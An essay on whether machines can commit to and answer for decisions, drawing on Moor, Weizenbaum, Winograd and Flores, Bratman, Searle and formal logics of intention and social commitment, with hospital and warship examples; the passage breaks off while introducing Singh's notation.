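# Commitment, Care and Responsibility: Whether a Machine Can Answer for a Decision

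## The question, and the words it uses

Doctors, loan officers and military commanders now make many of their decisions with computer programs that compare the options and recommend one. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers disagree about how much of such a decision belongs to the machine. One position is that a machine can work out which option is best but cannot commit to it, because nothing matters to a machine, and so it can never be responsible for the result. The most serious application of this position is in automated warfare, where the result may be someone's death.

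A hospital case shows what is in dispute. A patient has a severe bacterial infection, and the laboratory has not yet identified the organism. A program uses the test results so far and the patient's allergies and kidney function to recommend a drug and a dose. The physician on duty reads the recommendation, agrees with it and signs the order. The drug destroys the patient's kidneys, and his family asks who decided to give it to him.

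Programs of roughly this kind are about fifty years old. The philosopher James Moor described one of them, MYCIN, in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), an early defence of computer decision making. He reported that MYCIN applied more than 200 rules to advise physicians on drugs for bacterial infections, and that experts in a preliminary evaluation found 75% of its recommendations acceptable.

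The physician signed, so the family will probably turn to her first. She may reply that she would have picked a different drug without the program. The designers never met the patient, and the hospital told its staff to use their own judgment. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) holds the designer responsible for how the system is built and performs, and the treating physician responsible for acting on its output, a division most people would recognise. It assigns no responsibility to the program, on the ground that guilt, shame and punishment hardly apply to machines.

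This division works best if the physician used real judgment in approving the decision, but approval can involve much less judgment than that. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military plane and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Two warships nearby had identified the airliner correctly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, their captains did not dispute the mistake because they assumed that the Vincennes's Aegis system, which could track and target aircraft automatically, gave its crew information the captains lacked.

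### The thesis in three steps

The position that a machine cannot answer for a decision breaks down into three claims:

1. Deciding has a logic part and a commitment part.
2. Commitment requires care.
3. Whatever cannot commit cannot be responsible.

None of these mentions machines. The conclusion about machines also requires the claim that machines cannot care, which needs its own defence.

The logic part of a decision is working out which option follows from given facts, probabilities and values. In the hospital example, this means working out which drug follows from the test results, the likely organisms, and how bad kidney damage is compared with death. Once those inputs are fixed, it doesn't matter who works out the answer. A medical student could get it right as an exercise without deciding anything about the patient.

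Commitment is the act by which someone adopts an option as their own and becomes bound to it and answerable for it. The physician commits when she signs the order. From then on she has to watch the patient's kidneys, change the order if she is wrong, and face the family. A colleague who read the same screen and agreed with her has taken on none of these duties.

Proponents of the thesis use "care" to mean the condition in which things matter to someone, so that success and failure make a difference to them. *Can Machines Be in Language?* (Denning and Rousse, 2024), a column in Communications of the ACM, describes care as what separates the things that matter from the things that do not, and as more than a feeling of affection. A physician who finds her patient insufferable can care in this sense, if she counts his recovery as a success and his decline as a failure. Care also lasts, and *Care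 at the Edge of Automation* (Rousse, 2025) describes it as binding our lives to people, places and projects, which suggests why someone might think that commitment depends on it.

Not everyone accepts that a decision has a commitment part. Moor distinguished a narrow sense of "making a decision", which is just arriving at an option (as when a conjuror asks someone to pick a card), from a broad sense that also includes investigating and evaluating the alternatives. He argued that computers make decisions in the broad sense too. His example was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions and used the scores to select a move. If deciding consists only of investigating, evaluating and selecting, then the program decided, and no part of the decision was left for a human to supply.

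Moor also considered the reply that the people who use a computer really make the decisions. He thought it confused the ability to make decisions with the power to make them. Plenty of people could make a US president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power to, which comes from an election. People can delegate power to a computer in much the same way.

This is a serious challenge because it offers a more modest explanation of what the colleague at the physician's shoulder lacked. He lacked authority, because the hospital had put someone else in charge of the patient. On that view, a hospital could close the gap between recommending and deciding by letting the program order drugs directly. A defender of the thesis has to show that there would still be no one who stood to that order as the physician stood to hers. Denning and Rousse say the missing element is taking a stand,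 accepting risk and being open to others' assessments, none of which an administrator can confer by changing a program's permissions.

### Five senses of "responsible"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made up a story about a sea captain to show the different meanings of "responsible". Johnson reprints it in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety, but he got drunk every night and lost the ship with everyone aboard. He said the storms were responsible for the loss. The doctors considered him sane and therefore responsible for his actions, and the courts found him responsible too. Hart sorted these uses into role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility. Capacity responsibility means having the psychological capacities a person needs before anyone can fairly blame him.

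Liability in Hart's list can cover both paying for a harm and explaining it. It helps to separate the two when discussing machines, because a machine's defenders might claim that it can do one without claiming that it can do the other.

| Sense | Meaning | Example from the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Having brought an outcome about, with or without fault | The drug destroyed the patient's kidneys |
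| Role responsibility | Having the duties that come with a position | The physician on duty must check the doses she signs for |
| Answerability | Being someone from whom others can properly demand reasons for an act | The family asks the physician why she chose this drug |
| Accountability | Being open to blame, sanction or a demand for amends for an act | The medical board reprimands her for overlooking a kidney test |
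| Liability | A legal duty to bear the cost of a harm, which may hold without fault | The manufacturer pays for a defect that no reasonable care would have caught |

Answerability is the least familiar of these and the most important for what follows. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, treats it as the basic kind of responsibility, an ability to give an account of oneself as a rational being by offering a justification or an excuse. Someone who acted for a foolish reason, and says so, has still answered. An explanation that treats the agent as an object does not count as an answer. If someone shoves a man into a bystander, the man plays much the same part as a falling object would, and there is no point in asking him for his reasons unless he could have done something as he fell.

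A person whose excuse succeeds can be answerable for what she did without being accountable for it. Suppose the physician tells the family that the laboratory sent her another patient's results. If that is true and she could not have noticed, she may escape blame altogether. But she escapes it by answering, and on Gardner's view a person who offers an excuse affirms her basic responsibility. Answering also takes two parties and happens after the event. *Moral and Criminal Responsibility*, a chapter that builds on the philosopher Gary Watson's work, stresses that those who demand an answer must be ready to listen to it, and that the person must have the relevant capacities both when she acts and when she is called to answer.

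Writers on machines do not agree on what "accountable" and "responsible" mean. *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models* (2020) cites one work in which a non-human agent can be accountable but not responsible, because responsibility would require actual intentions, and another in which nobody can be accountable for something without first being responsible for it. So two people who disagree over whether a machine "can be held accountable" may only be using the word differently. Gardner complains that philosophers often use whichever sense of responsibility suits their argument at the time.

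The dispute over machines is about answerability, and about accountability so far as it depends on answerability. Nobody denies that programs cause harm. Liability doesn't settle the dispute either, since a legislature can make a blameless company pay without taking a view on whether a machine commits to anything. Roles are a slightly harder case. A hospital can assign a program the task of checking doses, but whether the program then has a duty, as opposed to a function, seems to depend on whether anyone could properly call it to answer for a lapse.

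MYCIN, for example, could explain its requests for information and its conclusions by citing its rules. Moor used these explanations only as evidence of the program's competence, which leaves open whether they count as answering for a decision. A defender of the thesis would say that the rules record the reasoning of the people who supplied them, so the explanation gives a physician those people's reasons. An opponent could reply that a junior doctor also gets most of her reasons from textbooks. They disagree about what makes a reason one's own, and better explanations from the program will not settle that.

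The claim that only something that can commit can be responsible has a further difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most analyses of moral responsibility share at least three conditions: the person had some causal control over the outcome, could know and consider the possible consequences, and was free to choose. Commitment is not one of them. A defender of the claim therefore has to show either that choosing freely involves commitment or that the usual list is incomplete.

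Even if the whole thesis is true and the machine is not responsible, it does not follow that somebody else is. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* concludes that responsibility stays with people, as it does for any other complex technology. Goetze (2023), in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, is less sure, because the people around a system may lack the control and knowledge that blame normally requires when the system acts without human approval and its makers cannot predict its outputs. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a machine causes a wrong and no one can fairly be blamed for it.

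### Where the thesis comes from

The best-known statement of the conclusion is a page of large capitals attributed to a 1979 IBM training course. According to the page, a computer "can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make management decisions. Willison, in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the image to a Twitter post of February 2017, whose author said that it came from internal training in 1979. That person's word is the only evidence for the date and origin. A flood destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's archives could not locate a copy, which proves little either way, since branch offices apparently often produced material that never reached the archives.

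The page also gives no reason for its premise, but Goetze does, using the example of a loan application. An applicant turned down by a human adviser can ask for reasons, call them biased, and complain to a supervisor or regulator. If a program makes the decision instead, the applicant may get no reasons and has nothing to gain by blaming the program. Goetze adds that the problem remains however accurate the program is, because even a very accurate one makes some errors and someone has to answer for them.

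Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores gave a deeper reason in their book *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), which treats language as a way of making commitments to other people. In a passage that *Creativity And Commitment* reproduces, they wrote that "a computer can never enter into a commitment", although it can convey the commitments of its designers. They connected this to responsibility, arguing that we treat other people as responsible beings and that being able to enter into commitments is an essential part of being human.

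Rousse, a philosopher, places his work in a tradition that runs from Hubert Dreyfus's attacks on artificial intelligence in the 1960s and 1970s through Winograd and Flores to the column he wrote with the computer scientist Peter Denning in February 2024. That column made care central and applied the argument to large language models, which generate text by predicting likely next words. Rousse and Denning's evidence that these models make no commitments is that we hold the designers responsible when a model causes damage. This reverses the thesis by inferring a lack of commitment from a lack of responsibility, and it will not persuade anyone who doubts that we are right to excuse the machine.

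"Logic part" and "commitment part" are plain labels for Denning and Rousse's contrast between inference, which anyone can check from outside, and commitment, which a person can make only in the first person. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who became a critic of his field, drew a related contrast in 1976 between deciding and choosing. *Computer Power and Human Reason*, from the SSRC's Just Tech, summarises him as saying that deciding is computation, which people can program, while choosing takes judgment and draws on things like emotion. He worried partly about the quality of computers' judgment, because he thought they would always lack compassion and wisdom. A machine with perfect judgment would resolve that worry, but not the one about commitment.

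Denning was already using a version of the contrast in the 1980s, when the programs in question were expert systems, which apply rules written in advance. *Blindness in Designing Intelligent Systems* (Denning, 1988) distinguished description, action and commitment, and credited Flores with the idea of commitment as the source of action. Denning thought expert systems were suited to problem-solving, which he broke into three operations: state the problem and its context precisely, list the possible solutions, and select one with sufficient payoff at low cost. The last two belong to the logic part. The first is harder to place, because somebody has to decide what the problem is and what will count as a payoff before anything can be calculated.

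## What calculation settles in a decision and what it leaves open

The result of a calculation depends heavily on what someone has chosen to count as a payoff. Suppose a warship's radar picks up an approaching aircraft that does not answer the ship's calls. It is either an attacker or an airliner, and the commander can shoot it down or hold fire. Decision theorists would compare her two options by their expected loss, which is the harm of a bad outcome multiplied by its probability.

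Let p be the probability that the aircraft is hostile. Let C be the cost of shooting down an airliner and H the cost of failing to stop an attacker, both in the same units. If the commander engages, things go wrong only if the aircraft is civilian, so her expected loss is (1 − p)C. If she holds fire, things go wrong only if it is hostile, so her expected loss is pH. Engaging is better when (1 − p)C is smaller than pH, and rearranging this gives a rule:

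Engage when p > C / (C + H)

Suppose that C is 900, H is 100, and the ship's software estimates p at 0.92. The threshold is 0.9, so the commander should engage. A second commander thinks that shooting down an airliner would be twice as bad, and sets C at 1,800. She has the same radar, estimate and formula, but her threshold is about 0.95, so she should hold fire.

| C (with H = 100, p = 0.92) | Threshold for p | Expected loss if she engages | Expected loss if she holds fire | Better option |
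|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.900 | 72 | 92 | Engage |
| 1,150 | 0.920 | 92 | 92 | Neither |
| 1,800 | 0.947 | 144 | 92 | Hold fire |

Only the ratio of C to H matters, since multiplying both by ten does not change the decision. At p = 0.92, engaging is better as long as shooting down an airliner is less than 11.5 times as bad as letting an attacker through. Radar data cannot show whether it is 9 times as bad, as one commander believes, or 18 times, as the other does. Better data could still make their disagreement irrelevant to the decision. At p = 0.99 both commanders should engage, and at p = 0.5 both should hold fire. They disagree about whether to engage only when p is between 0.9 and about 0.947.

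The formula also leaves out some facts, but these are easy to add. Suppose the ship's missiles would certainly bring down an airliner, but an attacker would evade them 30% of the time. The first commander's expected loss from engaging then rises by 0.92 × 0.3 × 100, from 72 to 99.6, and she should hold fire too. A better calculation fixes this mistake in the logic part of the decision, but it can't settle a dispute about C.

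### Who sets the values

In *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, US Air Force officers DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021) split a choice to use force into four steps: list the options, define the possible results, estimate how likely each result is under each option, and weigh the results against each other. They would give the first three steps mostly to machines, partly because people are bad at judging probabilities, and leave the fourth to people.

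They illustrate the fourth step with a commander who gives 1,000 points to destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and −500 to losing a fighter jet. She should then be indifferent between destroying one carrier with no losses and destroying two carriers at the cost of two fighters, since both score 1,000. If she strongly prefers one, she should change the points. So the points record what she already prefers, and she can't use them to find out what to prefer.

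People can easily lose sight of who supplied the values. Moor imagined a company spokesman announcing that a computer had decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer had only worked out which 20% of employees had the least seniority. Someone else had decided to lay off 20% of employees and to select them by seniority. A navy that said its computer "decided" to engage at p = 0.92 would be hiding someone's choice of 900 in much the same way.

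Perhaps a machine could learn the values itself. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?*, DeVita describes a proposal by the philosophers Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua Skorburg to train programs on ethical rules and surveys of people's moral judgments, after removing features that reflect bias. In their example of choosing who should receive a donated kidney, medical compatibility and time on the waiting list count, but race doesn't. On the warship, a figure drawn from many people's answers would replace the commander's 900. Somebody would still have to choose whom to survey and which answers to discard as biased.

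DeVita doubts the proposal for a different reason. He thinks people learn what matters morally by living among other people, and that in an emergency the facts and the moral considerations interact in ways too complex to compute. His main example is an emergency room overwhelmed after a pile-up, where physicians keep revising their priorities as patients' conditions change. The example illustrates the difficulty but doesn't show that no program could keep up with those changes.

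Moor wanted to judge computers by their results, but he held that they should never decide our basic goals and values, or the priorities among them. By definition we have no further values against which to check such a decision, and we want computers to work for our ends. He thought this rule would restrict computers very little, since people rarely change their basic values. The warship case suggests that it may cover more decisions than he expected. Both commanders agree that the lives of passengers and sailors matter, but the ratio of C to H is a priority among basic values, and it could reasonably change with the number of people on the airliner or the ship.

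The commander may also have no ratio to give. DeWees and colleagues note that commanders can be torn even with perfect information, for example when they know that a mission will succeed and that the pilot will die. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that being torn between options is different from finding them equally good. If two options were equal, any small improvement to one would make it the better option, but in hard choices this often doesn't happen. Someone torn between a career in law and one in philosophy would probably still be torn if the law firm offered slightly more money. Chang concludes that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equal.

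A single scale of points can't represent this, because one score is always higher than, lower than or equal to another. As a rough example, the commander might find every ratio between 9 and 18 defensible and have no reason to favour any of them. She would then know what to do if p were 0.85 or 0.97, but not if it were 0.92. Some other philosophers think "better than" is vague in such cases, and others think there is a true ranking that the person can't see, in which case more thought might help. On Chang's view more thought won't help, because the reasons the person already has don't settle the choice. Chang holds that the person can still commit to one of the options and so give herself a reason to take it, which would make commitment part of how people settle hard choices.

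### When deliberation stops

The commander also has to decide when to stop deliberating, and she can calculate that too. Suppose a second check would identify the aircraft with certainty, but an attacker would have a 30% chance of getting through while she waited for it. The expected loss from waiting is 0.92 × 0.3 × 100, or 27.6, which is far below the 72 from engaging at once, so she should wait. If an attacker's chance of getting through were 80%, the expected loss from waiting would be 73.6, and she should fire now.

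But she can't settle every such question by calculation, because working out whether to wait takes time, and so does working out whether that is worth working out. At some point a limit has to come from outside the calculation. Samuel's checkers program, Moor's main example of a computer that makes decisions, had such a limit and looked only a few moves ahead before playing. Moor quotes Samuel's estimate that exploring every path through the game would involve about 10^40 moves and take 10^21 centuries, even at three moves per billionth of a second.

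People also stop short, because time runs out or further thought seems pointless, so stopping is a poor candidate for something only people can do. But someone has to decide how much time a decision gets. Weizenbaum discussed a memorandum to the US Navy in which the engineer Jay Forrester wrote that human organisations communicated internally too slowly for modern air warfare, whatever the advantages of human judgment. According to *computer power conserves power* (2021), a blog post on Weizenbaum's book, Weizenbaum thought the military could have given up making such decisions or reorganised itself to make them better, but computers allowed it to keep its centralised planning. If a commander has only thirty seconds to decide, choices other people made years earlier may be part of the reason.

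### From the result to the act

Suppose the commander has settled on her values and has no time left. She knows that engaging has the lower expected loss, but nobody has fired yet.

Lewis Carroll described a similar gap in his short dialogue *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* (1895). Achilles presents the Tortoise with two premises and a conclusion:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
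- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not accept that Z follows from them. So Achilles asks him to accept a further premise, C, that if A and B are true then Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still does not accept Z. Achilles then needs premise D, that if A, B and C are true then Z must be true. Months later Achilles is still writing down premises, and the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps.

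Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in an introduction to the dialogue, report that nobody published a reply in Carroll's lifetime, though philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic. An online edition of Carroll's text presents it as an argument that no logical inference can be justified. A less drastic reading is that a rule of inference is not another premise, and that at some point a reasoner has to draw the conclusion, however many premises she lists. The commander could write down that she ought to take the option with the lower expected loss, and then that if she ought to take it, she should engage. She would have more premises but would not yet have engaged.

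Carroll's story probably does not show that commitment is what Achilles's notebook lacks, though someone who considers commitment a separate part of deciding might say so. A program that applies a rule of inference produces the conclusion without first needing the rule as a premise. So machines seem able to draw conclusions, and drawing them belongs to the logic part of a decision.

The commander can also draw the conclusion and still not act on it. She may distrust the estimate of p, or be unwilling to kill anyone on the basis of a calculation. She has then accepted that engaging has the lower expected loss, but has not adopted it as what she will do. Carroll's regress suggests that adopting an option can't consist in accepting another sentence about it, but leaves open what adopting does consist in.

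### Weizenbaum's contrast and Moor's reply

Weizenbaum thought that judgment and calculation differ in kind. David Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024) quotes him as saying that "judgment" is the wrong word for how computers reach decisions, because they apply only logic and the process can have just one outcome. According to a summary of his book in dusan's *Joseph Weizenbaum* (2010), judgment can compare apples and oranges without turning both into numbers.

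The commander turned both into numbers when she set C and H. If Chang is right, these numbers may misrepresent what she values, which gives Weizenbaum some support. But she still has to fire or hold fire. If she fires at p = 0.92, a critic can say that she treated shooting down an airliner as less than 11.5 times as bad as a successful attack, whether or not she thought about it in those terms.

Weizenbaum allowed that computers might reach correct decisions in law and psychiatry, but objected that they would always do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry, 2023, *The Limits of Computation*). Lecture notes from the University of St Andrews, *What computers shouldn't do*, list battlefield planning among the tasks he would have kept from computers. They also give a more practical reason, which is that large AI programs are incomprehensible. Someone may know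 how the chess computer Deep Blue works and still not know why it made a particular move against Garry Kasparov.

Moor replied that Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A physician from outside a community may treat its members better than anyone inside it could, and a computer that has never had an infection may be very good at choosing drugs to treat one. Moor also argued that "bases" could mean either the computer's internal workings or the justifications it could offer, and that Weizenbaum had not shown that people must always reject either.

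Moor treats how well a computer makes a given kind of decision as an empirical question. The evidence we need depends on how clear the standards for that decision are. A horse bettor either wins or loses, so we can judge him by a long record of bets, even if he can't explain his picks. Whether someone chose the right career is harder to judge, so we have to look at the reasons for the choice.

Both kinds of evidence apply to the warship. A navy could test the software's probability estimates against aircraft whose identity it later learned. If the estimates are accurate, about 92 in 100 of the aircraft given a probability of 0.92 should turn out to be hostile. The navy has no comparable test for whether 900 was the right value of C. Moor's approach therefore works much better for p than for C and H, and his own exception for basic values roughly matches this division.

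He also denied that a decision has to be conscious. Drivers in heavy traffic make complex decisions while thinking about something else. If he is right, the commander's sense of having chosen does not prove that she added anything to the calculation. Slides from the University of Southampton go further and answer the objection that computers can't choose by saying it isn't clear that people can either. This reply removes Weizenbaum's contrast only by putting human choice in doubt too.

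Moor and Weizenbaum were closer on responsibility than their dispute suggests. Moor set aside whether a computer could be a person and assumed that the computers he was discussing were not. He said they were causally, but not legally or morally, responsible for their decisions. He thought people had a continuing responsibility to ask how competent a program was and why they should use it rather than a person. So someone can agree with Moor that programs make decisions and still think that only people answer for those decisions.

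### Whether a threshold set in advance closes the gaps

So far the commander has read the result and decided whether to act on it. Suppose instead that the navy connects the software to the launcher. Before the ship sails, its officers set C at 900 and H at 100. The program has thirty seconds to assess each aircraft, and it fires if p is above 0.9 when the time is up. Someone might say that this closes all three gaps, because the officers have set the values, the time limit ends the deliberation, and the program acts on the result. DeWees and colleagues accept a version of this, holding that commanders can build their control and responsibility into the system beforehand so that it can run at machine speed when necessary.

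The timer settles when deliberation stops. The values are also set, but only because the officers chose them, and they might not have thought about an airliner with 400 people on board. They could make C rise with the estimated number of passengers, but then they would also have to choose how steeply. If the reasons don't favour either option at 0.92, the threshold still produces an action, as a coin toss would. Chang could say that the officers committed themselves when they chose the ratio, while a sceptic would say that they just picked one.

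Adoption is harder, because the officers adopted a policy, not the option of shooting down this particular aircraft, which they knew nothing about. If 100 aircraft approach with p at 0.92, the program will fire at all of them, and if the estimates are accurate, about eight will be airliners. An officer who understands this and approves the threshold takes on something like the responsibility of a physician who signs a standing order to give a drug to every patient with certain symptoms. The physician is answerable for the order even when absent from the bedside.

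So commitment can come before the calculation, perhaps by months, and a person doesn't always need to approve each result. Moor even thought people should sometimes be unable to intervene. He saw a strong case for removing the override if computers drove more safely than people and accidents rose sharply whenever people overrode them.

The comparison with a standing order works only if somebody understood the threshold and adopted it. Suppose the manufacturer delivered the system with C set at 900 and the officers never looked at the setting. The program would fire at the same aircraft at the same moment, but no one on the ship would have adopted the policy. Weizenbaum raised a similar worry in 1972. In a passage Berry quotes, he wrote that no human was any longer responsible for the machine's output and that this left no basis for challenging it. He thought the problem had other sources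 besides machines, and he also quoted Hannah Arendt's complaint that the people who made and carried out policy had calculated instead of judging.

A defender of machine decisions could reply that in the case of the unexamined setting, the program still acted on the result. Whether that amounts to adopting the result depends on what a commitment involves beyond reliably acting on a rule.

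## What a commitment is and which parts of it a machine can have

Suppose a hospital needs 200 doses of an antibiotic. The manager of a drug supplier promises to deliver them by noon on Friday if the hospital pays by Monday. Her commitment has three components:

- Persistence: she treats the delivery as settled and doesn't reopen the matter without cause.
- Public obligation: the hospital may rely on her, and may complain if the doses don't come.
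- Personal stake: if the doses don't come, the failure counts as her own.

These components usually go together, but a person can have some without the others. Someone who privately resolves to stop smoking has persistence and a stake but no obligation to anyone. A swindler who takes the hospital's money and never means to deliver has an obligation but no persistence, and he has no stake because he doesn't mind failing. A machine could likewise have some components and lack the rest, so anyone who claims that machines can't commit should say which one is missing.

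### Persistence

Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, pointed out in *Two Faces of Intention* that people are planning creatures, who often settle in advance what they will do. He used this point to argue against the view, held by several philosophers in the 1970s, that intending to do something is just a combination of desires and beliefs about doing it.

The manager may want to send her only van to the hospital on Friday and also want to send it to a clinic that pays better, but her plan can include only one of the trips. On Bratman's account, once she intends the hospital delivery, that intention will normally control what she does on Friday. Until then, she will tend not to reconsider it. It also gives her more to plan, since she has to find a driver and turn the clinic down.

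In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman attributed this stability to people's limited resources for thinking and their need to coordinate. A manager who reconsidered the best use of her van every ten minutes would get little else done, and no hospital could plan around her.

A critic could object that sticking to a plan is irrational whenever dropping it would turn out better. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart had made a similar complaint about keeping to a moral rule when breaking it would do more good, a practice he called rule worship. Bratman's reply focuses on cases where people don't deliberate about whether to reconsider. The manager, for example, doesn't think about the clinic again, because she has a habit of leaving settled deliveries alone. Bratman argued that, within limits, we can judge such habits by their consequences without judging each occasion separately.

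A machine seems capable of all of this. Bratman worked with AI researchers on a design for a program that, by default, discards any option that conflicts with its current plan. An override lets through a few options that might justify reconsidering the plan.

Persistence is different from reliably acting on a rule, though. A warship program that fires whenever the probability of an attack exceeds 0.9 has no persistence in Bratman's sense, because it has no plan to keep or abandon. People can also be persistent but unreliable, like someone who keeps trying for years to finish a novel without succeeding.

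### What a promise adds

The manager could have planned the delivery without telling anyone, but by promising it, she gave the hospital a claim on her. Promising is a speech act, something a person does by saying it. An article on language-action theory in Communications of the ACM traces the idea to the philosopher John Austin, whose examples include "You are hired". The article credits him with the view that every speech act is a commitment that affects other people.

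John Searle worked out what a speaker has to do to make a promise in his book *Speech Acts* (1969). Apart from conditions about hearing and understanding the words, he required roughly the following:

- The speaker says that she will do something in the future.
- The hearer would prefer her to do it, and she believes this.
- It isn't obvious to both of them that she would do it anyway.
- She intends to do it.
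- She intends her words to put her under an obligation to do it.

The hearer's preference for the act distinguishes a promise from a threat. Searle considered the last condition essential. He relaxed the fourth, the intention to act, because an insincere promise is still a promise. An insincere speaker doesn't intend to do what she says, but she takes responsibility for having that intention, and the hearer can hold her to the promise.

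On Searle's account, the obligation depends on the speaker intending to bind herself, whether or not she means to keep her word. A machine that cannot intend anything therefore cannot promise, whatever it says. Someone could instead base the obligation on what the hearer may reasonably take the words to mean. This would make it easier to imagine a machine promising, but it raises the problem of who owes the hospital its doses.

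Winograd and Flores used speech act theory to describe how people get work done together. They called the basic pattern a "conversation for action" and drew it as a diagram of states with a limited set of moves from each.

The hospital starts by requesting the doses for Wednesday. The supplier can promise them, refuse, or make a counteroffer, such as delivery on Friday. The hospital can accept the counteroffer, propose something else or withdraw. If it accepts, the supplier owes the delivery. The supplier then does the work and reports that it is complete. The hospital checks the delivery and either declares itself satisfied, which closes the conversation, or rejects the report because only 150 doses came. A rejected report returns both parties to the state they were in after the promise. The conversation can also end badly if the supplier goes back on its word or the hospital cancels the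 request.

The diagram records only what the parties say to each other, so it leaves out the van. The delivery counts as complete when the hospital accepts it, and the hospital could accept 190 doses or reject 200 because they arrived warm.

A program can easily keep track of such a conversation. In the 1980s Flores's company sold The Coordinator, an email system whose users labelled their messages as requests, promises and so on. The system recorded its users' promises but made none itself. According to a later retrospective in Communications of the ACM, real communication is more complex than simple speech-act theory suggests, since one message can combine several speech acts or be deliberately ambiguous. For example, "I'll see what I can do about Friday" could be a weak promise or a polite refusal, but a writer choosing from a menu of labels has to pick one.

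### Whose failure it is

Personal stake is the hardest component to define, because a failure can count as someone's own in two ways. If the antibiotics don't arrive, other people attribute the failure to the manager, and she may lose the contract. She may also mind the failure herself, perhaps because patients needed the drug or because she had given her word.

People can attribute failures to a program. An online marketplace could lower a program's rating after a failed delivery, and the program's designers could make it put more effort into later deliveries to protect that rating. But minding the lower rating seems to require care, because a loss has to matter to someone before they can mind it.

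In their Communications of the ACM column, Denning and Rousse describe promising as "setting a stake in the future" and then guiding one's actions accordingly. They argue that language models can't yet do this, partly because they have no physical presence with which to carry out future actions and no emotional susceptibility when a relationship breaks down. Engineers can probably fix the lack of physical presence, since a program can already send a van. Emotional susceptibility is closer to what the thesis requires.

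### A goal that a program keeps

*Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990), by the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, puts much of Bratman's account into formal logic. It begins with a story about a household robot called Willie. Its owner asks for a beer, and Willie agrees but does something else instead. The manufacturer makes Willie more committed, and the next time it brings the beer even though the owner has said "never mind". After further adjustments, Willie fetches the last bottle, smashes it and rolls away. Its specification let it drop a commitment only once the commitment was fulfilled or impossible to fulfil, and smashing the bottle made this one impossible.

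Cohen and Levesque wanted a definition that would exclude all three robots. It describes a persistent goal, held by an agent x, to bring about an outcome p for a reason q:

P-R-GOAL(x, p, q) =
GOAL(x, LATER p)
∧ BEL(x, ¬p)
∧ BEFORE(D, ¬GOAL(x, LATER p))

D stands for the acceptable grounds for dropping the goal:

D = BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p) ∨ BEL(x, ¬q)

GOAL covers what the agent has chosen and BEL covers what it believes. LATER p means p is false now but will be true at some point, and □¬p means p will never be true. BEFORE(a, b) means if b ever happens, a happens first. ¬, ∧ and ∨ stand for "not", "and" and "or".

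Suppose the supplier uses a program to manage its orders. Then x is the program, p is "the hospital has its 200 doses", and q is "the hospital still wants them". The first two lines require the program to have chosen a future in which the hospital gets the doses, and to believe that it doesn't have them yet. The BEFORE line supplies the persistence. If the program ever drops the goal, it must first have come to believe one of these:

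- The hospital has the doses.
- The hospital will never get them.
- The hospital no longer wants them.

A better offer from a clinic isn't on the list, so the first Willie doesn't meet the definition. The second should have dropped its goal because q became false when the owner said "never mind". Smashing the bottle is ruled out because the logic requires an agent's goals to be consistent. While Willie has the goal of delivering the beer, it cannot also have the goal of making delivery impossible.

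Cohen and Galescu (2023), in *Eva*, described a working spoken dialogue system based on this logic. In their example, a user asks about Covid vaccination centres, and Eva infers that she probably wants a vaccination. It asks her age. When she asks why, it uses its own plan to explain that it has to determine whether she is eligible, and then asks for her age again. If Eva learns that she no longer wants an appointment, it can drop the goal of making one and any parts of the plan that depended on that goal.

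Cohen and Galescu also loosened the definition. The 1990 version lets an agent drop a goal for lack of a reason only if it believes that q, the reason, is false. Eva can drop the goal as soon as it no longer believes that q is true. Suppose the supplier's program loses its connection to the hospital and can't tell whether the order still stands. It has to keep trying to deliver under the older rule, but it may stop under Eva's. People disagree about such cases too, and a hospital would probably prefer the older rule.

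*Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) describes three faults that Munindar Singh, a computer scientist, found in the original logic. First, an agent can't intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. A driver who has just rung the hospital's bell believes that he has rung it, so he can't have a persistent goal of having rung it, and his second ring isn't intentional. Second, an agent with two intentions has to know in advance how to interleave every step of both plans, which no driver with two deliveries does. Third, under certain assumptions, an agent's persistent goal has to come true even if the agent does nothing about it.

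Creel and colleagues fixed these faults without giving up the basic idea. They tied each intended action to an expected outcome, so the driver's second ring can be meant for whoever is near the door now. They also added a weaker kind of intention that doesn't require a complete plan, and an assumption that agents don't put things off forever. The early difficulties therefore look like ordinary mistakes in a theory, and they give little support to the idea that persistence can't be formalized at all.

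The definition includes no one to whom the agent owes the outcome. The hospital appears only in q, as a reason for the goal, and it has no standing to complain.

### Commitment as a debt

Singh went on to formalize the obligation itself. He worked on multiagent systems, in which independent programs deal with each other, often for different owners. In *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh (1999) identified the main operations on "social commitments". A later essay, *Commitments in multiagent systems*, separates these from the "psychological" commitments of a single agent to its own plans. A social commitment has a debtor, who owes something, and a creditor, to whom the debtor owes it:

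C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)

The debtor commits to the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds. The delivery promise becomes:

C(supplier, hospital, payment by Monday, 200 doses by noon on Friday)

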